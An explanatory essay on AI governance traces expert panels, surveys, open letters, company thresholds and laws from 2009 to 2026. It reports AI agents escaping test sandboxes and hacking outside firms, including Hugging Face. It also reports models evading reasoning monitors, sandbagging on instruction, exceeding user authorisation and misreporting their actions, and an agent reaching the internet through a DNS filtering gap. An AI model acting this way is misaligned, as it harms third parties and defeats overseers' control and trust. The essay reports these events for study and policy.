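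David McAllester's group, one of three on the panel, considered the pace of AI and the loss of control. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale, but they saw value in research on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely each version of it was. The group suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and directing attention back to nearer-term problems.

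These suggestions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to estimate its probability, the panel had little basis for assuring the public that one was unlikely. The chairs mention the scientists' "overall comfort" but do not explain it.

Milind Tambe's group, which dealt with nearer-term problems, discussed the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that could study a person for a long time and then act in secret. The chairs knew of no such case, but recommended working on defences before one appeared. David Waltz's group considered law and ethics, including who should pay when an autonomous system causes costly harm that nobody foresaw, and how people might react to machines that seem to care about them.

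In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the long-running project of that name to the panel. In practice, the panel therefore led to more study, and it proposed no rules for anyone building AI.

### The 2017 principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, company leaders and others to the same conference centre. They drew up 23 principles, keeping a principle only if at least 90% of those present agreed with it. Four of them bear directly on AGI:

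- race avoidance: developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety
- capability caution: as there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI
- shared benefit: AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible
- recursive self-improvement: developers should place strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves

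Capability caution comes close to correcting the 2009 panel, which had been ready to reassure the public about what AI would not do. But it does not commit signatories to a date for AGI, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2200 could sign it.

A promise to avoid a race is hard to keep if rivals cannot check it or punish a breach, because developers can still gain by cutting corners, as the race models describe. The principles provide for neither checks nor penalties.

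The 90% rule probably explains much of the vagueness, because it eliminated any proposal that more than a tenth of the participants disliked. One surviving principle favours trust and transparency among researchers, but none covers when to keep a discovery secret, so they would have been little help to the Prague scientist a year and a half later.

### GovAI's survey of 2023

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was much more specific. In 2023 it wrote 50 statements about what AGI laboratories should do and sent them to 92 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. GovAI's *New Survey* uses "AGI labs" to mean mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but also includes Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research.

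On average the experts agreed with all 50 statements. Support reached 98%, which is everyone but one person if all 51 answered, for each of these practices:

- assessing a model's risks before deploying it
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- letting third parties audit it
- restricting how people may use it
- red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave

Agreement was easy to reach because GovAI chose which experts to invite, and they could approve of every practice without having to rank the practices or pay for them. The results therefore do not show which of the 50 a laboratory should do first when it is short of staff and two weeks from a release.

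Even so, the survey marks a change from 2009. The experts included laboratory staff, so companies could not easily dismiss outside audits as something only their critics wanted. The question had also shifted from whether the danger was real to what a company should do about it day to day.

### The AAAI panel of 2025

AAAI returned to the subject sixteen years after Asilomar. Its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly in monthly calls. Seven people, including Horvitz and Selman, served on both panels. Another member, Virginia Dignum, had been a guest on the Prague panel. AAAI (2025) published their work as 17 chapters, including one on AGI with contributions from Yoshua Bengio and Google's Peter Norvig.

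Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the chapter on ethics and safety, set out the argument for worrying, which the 2009 panel had doubted. They argue that people are bad at specifying objectives, so a very capable system is likely to pursue the wrong ones, and that instrumental convergence would make the problem worse. They write that the field lacks the technical and regulatory means to deal with the risks of AI.

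They also explain why researchers took so long to say such things. AI had gone through several "winters", when it lost funding and respect because scientists had promised too much. Researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. This may account for some of the comfort in 2009, since scientists who had spent years apologising for other people's predictions were not ideal judges of new ones.

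AAAI also surveyed its wider community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough.

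These percentages may rest on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. Nearly all the percentages in the ethics chapter fit a total of 160 answers. For example, the 71.88% who favoured technical research as a way to tackle AI safety would be 115 out of 160. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the margin of error on the 76% would be about seven percentage points either way. People with strong views about AGI were probably also the most likely to answer.

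*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of the survey's respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI, which the other 23% preferred. Rossi would presumably agree with the majority, since she said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI should "augment human intelligence, not replace it".

But the two options are compatible. A company can pursue AGI directly and believe that the risk is acceptable, and most say they do. Few people would vote for an unacceptable risk, so the 77% vote for acceptable risk is weaker evidence than it seems, and the 23% vote for pursuing AGI directly may be more informative.

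The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, while 82% thought AGI developed by private companies should be publicly controlled. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% (82 + 70 − 100) held both views.

RTInsights describes the 70% majority as people who either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one, so the figure does not show that 70% thought a pause would be wrong. People in the second group might change sides if inspectors found a reliable way to check who was training what.

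"Publicly controlled" is also vague, because it could describe either a licensing agency or nationalisation. A respondent in Toronto who imagined a licensing agency might be horrified by nationalisation, especially by a foreign government.

### The scaling judgement after the models of 2026

According to The Decoder, the panel doubted current methods because they plan poorly over the long term, cannot learn continuously, and lack a structured memory for events. The researchers also saw large gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

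Parts of this scepticism have become less convincing. In March 2025, the month AAAI published its findings, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they recognised the actual humans, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the university. Sceptics now also have to explain GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and the proposed Navier–Stokes proof.

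The respondents who look most mistaken are the 62% who thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. They were not entirely wrong, since the software that checks formal proofs is symbolic, but it makes up far less than half of Astra.

The objection about learning has held up better. The adapter behind Astra's higher score helps within a game but does not change the model's weights, so it is a poor substitute for how an employee improves over a year in the job. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also asks why systems that outperform people at advanced mathematics sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. She notes that such failures have persisted as the systems progressed.

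Nobody can yet say whether the 76% were right, because researchers disagree about whether AGI has arrived and would also disagree about what counts as scaling. Some of the recent progress came from training models to reason at length before answering and from better software around them. Respondents might differ on whether that is a current approach or a new one.

In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, just over half of respondents still thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary. The questions and samples differed, so the fall from 76% only suggests that opinion has shifted. But a government that was relying on the sceptics to give it time had weak grounds for doing so even in 2025, and the sceptics are now only a bare majority.

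### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

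The signers ask the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They want the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown.

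The word "automated" refers to AI that does the work of building AI, which is the signers' concern and the first step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In 2009 a panel of eminent researchers advised telling the public that such an explosion was unlikely. Seventeen years later the signers, more than a thousand people who build AI systems, wanted a way to slow or stop it.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who has usually favoured going faster, then said society might need time to "harden" against new levels of capability.

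The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is the problem the race models describe. Better tools could help if the companies are in the situation that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, where each side would pause if it knew the other would. If inspectors could tell within a few days whether a data centre had begun a large training run, a company could agree to stop without relying on a competitor's word. If a company would rather race whatever the others do, inspection changes nothing unless somebody can also impose a penalty.

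OpenAI supported the idea as a company. It said that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" but did not specify when. Thezvi, who quotes the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that the groundwork has to come first, because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will fail or have to use much worse methods.

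Opponents of any slowdown, such as Vice President Vance and the American Enterprise Institute, had already argued that American restraint would benefit China. The signers' call for an international effort partly answers this objection, but the United States could build the tools and still find no other country willing to use them with it.

Other researchers want far more than tools. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Supporters of a ban could fairly complain that "Pacing the Frontier" postpones the hardest decision, which is when to slow or stop development.

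The signers' jobs are also a reason for suspicion, because newcomers may find it harder to catch up if a government sets the pace together with today's leading companies. But many signers presumably own shares in their employers and would lose money in a real slowdown, which makes the letter somewhat more credible than a rival's call for the same thing.

Open models are a more practical difficulty for a pause. Willison compares the letter with another from earlier that July, which defended open models and which Anthropic did not sign. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights, but he warned of authoritarian governments, cyberattacks and biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. If Bengio and colleagues are right about how far downloadable models lag behind private ones, a pause that binds only private models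 would lose much of its value within about a year. To prevent that, the developers of open models would have to join the pause or run out of stronger models to learn from.

### Where the recommendations agree and where they divide

All of these groups favour better testing. The 2009 panel wanted research on verifying what systems might do, and in 2025 three-quarters of those who answered AAAI's evaluation questions agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back research. Support for outside review came later. The co-chairs did not propose it in 2009, but almost all of GovAI's experts supported it in 2023. Conitzer and Russell have since asked whether AI research should face the kind of ethics review that is routine in medicine but rare in AI. Cooperation between developers or between states has had support since 2017.

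Tests and audits are relatively easy to agree on because they produce information without forbidding anything. Disagreements begin when a test goes badly and someone has to give something up.

- On pausing, most AAAI respondents opposed a halt, Hinton and Bengio want a ban on superintelligence, and the company employees want to be able to slow down later. Bengio contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI in the same year that he signed the call for a ban, so even one document can have people with very different policies behind it.
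- On openness, the 2017 principles favour transparency among researchers. Anthropic accepts open weights in general but emphasises the harm that people could do with them.
- On ownership, AAAI's respondents wanted public control of private AGI. The central request of "Pacing the Frontier" concerns speed, and a government could grant it in full while leaving AGI in private hands.

Nearly all this advice is for laboratories, governments or the profession as a whole. A lone scientist with a dangerous discovery could infer that an outsider should examine it before it is released, but none of these groups named an office to contact.

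### Who had no say

The 2025 panel and the 2026 letter came from almost entirely separate parts of the field. Nobody on the panel worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so its members were judging systems that other people built. Everyone who signed the letter worked at an AI company, so it did not include university researchers, who have less to lose from a slowdown but also know less about what one would involve.

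The public took part in neither the panels nor the open letters. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports an October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either banned completely or stopped until developers had proved it safe. About half expected expert-level AI within two years. Seven months earlier, 70% of AAAI's respondents had opposed a pause. The questions differ, since AGI need not be superhuman, and the institute campaigns for the policy that most respondents favored. Even so, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on whether researchers can speak for everyone else on this subject.

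The contributors were also geographically concentrated. North America, Asia and Europe supplied 92% of AAAI's respondents, and the other 8% came from Africa, Latin America and elsewhere. No member of the 2025 panel worked at a Chinese institution, and the companies the press named among the letter's signers were American or British. An international agreement on the pace of AI would need China's consent, but researchers in China had almost no part in writing the proposals.

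## How laboratories and governments have handled dangerous models

Advice from panels and open letters is not binding, and in every major case so far, the company that built a worrying model has decided for itself what to do with it. In one respect these companies had a harder choice than the Prague scientist, because their models were also useful.

### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue an invented news story for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a smaller version with about a twelfth as many weights.

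OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how people might misuse it. A group at Cornell University asked readers to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a 10-point scale. The medium version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the version released in August already wrote text that was nearly as credible as the full model's. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

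By then others had also built GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own copy and announced that he would publish it, but decided not to after talking to OpenAI staff and a safety researcher. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a replica that cost about $50,000 in computing. Leahy's restraint made no difference to what the public could download, an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which one party's decision to act is enough to override the restraint of others.

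In February 2019 nobody could be sure that GPT-2 was harmless, and delaying a text generator by nine months did society little damage. The model looks harmless today, and sceptics still cite it as a false alarm. The alarm may have done more damage later, if it made people slower to believe the next company that called its own model dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The next famous case involved a more concrete danger. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners. It is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare for its skill at finding security flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

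The partners belong to a programme called Project Glasswing. WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Everyone else received only a description of the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the description was 244 pages long and was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

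Anthropic followed the usual practice for software flaws, in which the discoverer tells the maker before telling the public. But this does little for a hospital running old software that nobody maintains. A small supplier outside the programme also had to wait for others to find the flaws in its software. Anthropic chose the partners, so a private company decided which firms would get a head start in defending themselves.

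The restriction was temporary. Anthropic had said it wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely one day, and by September it was selling Claude Fable 5.1 to the public. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, reports that Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model, while vetted defenders and researchers can use Mythos.

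### Capability thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

Several companies have written plans for what they will do when a model becomes dangerous enough. OpenAI's plan is called the Preparedness Framework, and the company's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how such a plan works.

1. **Define the danger.** The framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways to reach Critical. A model may find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. Or it may plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.
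2. **Test the model.** Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Since it might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
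3. **Decide whether it has crossed the line.** On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.
4. **Add safeguards.** At the Critical level these have to protect the model during development as well as after release.
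5. **Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.** An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began a broad release on 3 September. It gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

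The public and the testers use the same underlying model, so this kind of restriction depends on the model refusing forbidden requests. In OpenAI's tests with disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. OpenAI also uses filters and monitors suspicious accounts, so the success rate against the whole system should be lower.

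The evidence on what Astra does unprompted is mixed. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, to see whether the models would cheat. Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, which had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, found that Astra carried out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The set-ups differed, so both results can be right, but a government that had seen only OpenAI's would have been too reassured.

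OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses a weakness in the monitoring. Astra writes out its reasoning before acting, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intent, but Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to do badly on purpose without getting caught, it succeeded, and it could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. The monitors would therefore be less useful against a model that wanted to hide something, though the tests do not show that Astra does, because it was following the testers' instructions.

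The main defect of company thresholds is that the same company writes them, runs the tests, judges the results and earns money from the release. OpenAI's framework is also meant to restrain the race between companies, yet it allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, though OpenAI has to say so publicly.

### Harm before release

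In July 2026, unreleased experimental OpenAI models were taking a test of hacking ability when hundreds of AI agents escaped the closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the lawsuit described in TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

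OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Its statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), describes agents that can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar failures at other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Google disclosed this in September after a newspaper asked. Meta's Muse got onto the internet through a faulty test set-up and hacked another company.

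These incidents weaken the advice to keep a dangerous AGI secret, because secrecy does not affect what a model does while its developers are testing it. A scientist who withheld a hostile AGI but ran a few more experiments on it could still cause the disaster they were trying to prevent.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. The reported reasons concern the model's behaviour, not a new level of ability. It sometimes continued a task beyond what the user had authorised, without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

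*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, which customers want from an assistant that works alone for hours. But an assistant that keeps looking for a way around obstacles will sometimes get around one that was put there on purpose.

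Only OpenAI had the power to decide whether to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and in mid-November it still listed the model among those it was holding back. The case is encouraging because OpenAI gave up a planned product over a fault that few customers would have noticed at first. It also shows a gap in capability thresholds, which measure what a model can do but not what it tends to do. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the highest cyber level, but withheld its successor because of its tendencies.

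### The pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls the company introduced, including stronger isolation from the internet and software that monitors the models as they work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

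That rule was soon tested. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to consult a chatbot on the open internet. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop had failed and staff were confused about what was happening.

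OpenAI then paused training and much other use of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the rebuilt environment, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October. One of those flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found a way for agents at OpenAI to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

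On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In the Associated Press report, which ABC News and WPXI both published as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he attributes the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any particular incident. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so a six-week delay would equal half the lead of a company three months ahead.

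Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Something else may have caused the rise, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. This is weak evidence that caution harms a company less than its executives fear.

### What Anthropic had promised, and what Amodei proposed

The delay is surprising given Anthropic's policy change in February. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It instead promised to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

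This change is defensible, because in the race models a careful developer that stops alone may increase the danger. But a developer that promises to pause only when it has a comfortable lead may never have to, and it is least likely to have that lead when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's delay in November went further than the new policy required. The policy was therefore a poor guide to what the company would do, which is reassuring only while the people in charge remain cautious.

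Amodei explained his position in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators working inside AI companies
- coordination between companies on the pace of development
- cooperation between countries

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The order makes sense because an agreement about pace is worth little until somebody can check that it is being followed.

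Amodei says more about law in his second essay, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a "Part Two". He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. He also wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first.

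Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a related proposal within hours. They suggest that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that each company prove its safeguards are adequate before crossing the next limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify who would enforce the limits.

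They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. The measure is convenient because developers can track it during training, before a model can do anything dangerous. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, an important source of recent progress.

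### Evaluators inside the companies

The first results of Amodei's proposal came in November. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including partly trained models, source code and training data. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

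The evaluators' access falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry is unlikely to raise it on those terms.

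There are also real protections. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI expects to give Apollo deeper access over time but is not obliged to.

### Legal duties

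Governments have begun to require some of these practices. The main laws set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because officials can check that number more easily than a claim about a model's intelligence.

| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | General-purpose model duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
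| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Testing | Developers must test for and reduce large-scale risks | Large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it | Much as in California |
| Reporting | Serious incidents without undue delay | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | A voluntary code asks for outside evaluators in most cases | Developers disclose whether they used any | Much as in California |
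| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers reports of breaches | Covers staff who handle serious safety risks | General labour law applies |

California and New York define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, a useful provision after the Hugging Face incident. In the EU, a developer's duties mostly depend on putting its model on the market, so a model it never releases can fall outside them.

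Illinois protects a wider group of whistleblowers than California's AI law does. Its general Whistleblower Act covers employees in any industry who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under California's AI law, losing control of a model is a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack, so it may not qualify on that ground. But the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls.

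California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older and broader laws. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the rule against endangering or obstructing the public. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and warned the affected organisations, and that every major laboratory has had this problem. No court has tested the allegations.

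California's suit against OpenAI is the first by a state over these attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is an externality problem, and a win for the state would make developers pay for more of the harm their models do in testing.

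*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026. The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to remain in force.

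Trahan's new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not accepted the changes. President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main attempts to override those laws was a statute.

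### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It has still had some effect, because OpenAI presented its agreements with the four evaluators as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. The accord may also have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's earlier promise.

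Four days before the signing, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments. Neither limits what a developer may build, but the channel could help in an emergency. If escaped agents from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the attack was an accident or an act of war, and a call from Washington might help them decide correctly. But they would have to believe the call, which is harder without inspectors or earlier dealings to support it.

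### Whether the rules would reach a lone scientist

The Prague scientist would probably use too little computing to reach any of the computing thresholds in these laws. To illustrate with round figures, suppose one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

- To reach 10^26 operations, the American threshold, takes about 69 million chip-hours, or **$139 million**.
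- To reach 10^25 operations, the European threshold, takes about 7 million chip-hours, or **$14 million**.
- A scientist with $50,000 can pay for 25,000 chip-hours, or about **3.6 × 10^22 operations**.

The scientist's training run would be nearly 3,000 times too small to fall under the American laws and nearly 300 times too small to fall under the automatic European rule. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as dangerous because of its abilities, but only if it knows the model exists.

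Perhaps the most plausible way for one person to reach AGI first is to improve a downloaded model using little computing power. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a new developer only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This rule might not cover a clever final improvement, which could use as little as a thousandth.

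The EU law applies to individuals as well as companies, and California counts anyone who trains a model above the threshold as a frontier developer. But California requires safety plans only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small group with a rich patron could train a very large model and avoid the heaviest duties. None of these rules apply to a method that exists only on paper, because it involves no training run.

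Lawmakers had good reason to set the threshold high. One low enough to cover the scientist would also cover thousands of students and small firms whose models endanger nobody. But this means the laws depend on dangerous AI being expensive to build. If somebody finds a much cheaper way, the laws will not cover the projects that are easiest to keep secret and involve the fewest people.

Laws against hacking and public nuisance apply regardless of how much computing power is used, so they would cover a lone scientist whose AGI attacked somebody. But they apply mainly after the damage is done, and a person with $50,000 could pay for very little of it.

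An employee of a large laboratory has legal protections that the lone scientist, who has no employer, does not need. If the employee's job includes assessing serious risks, California forbids the company to punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. California must give members of the public a way to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, an option the worried researcher in Prague did not have in 2018. But an untested method is not an incident, and the official who opened the report would have no procedure for dealing with it.
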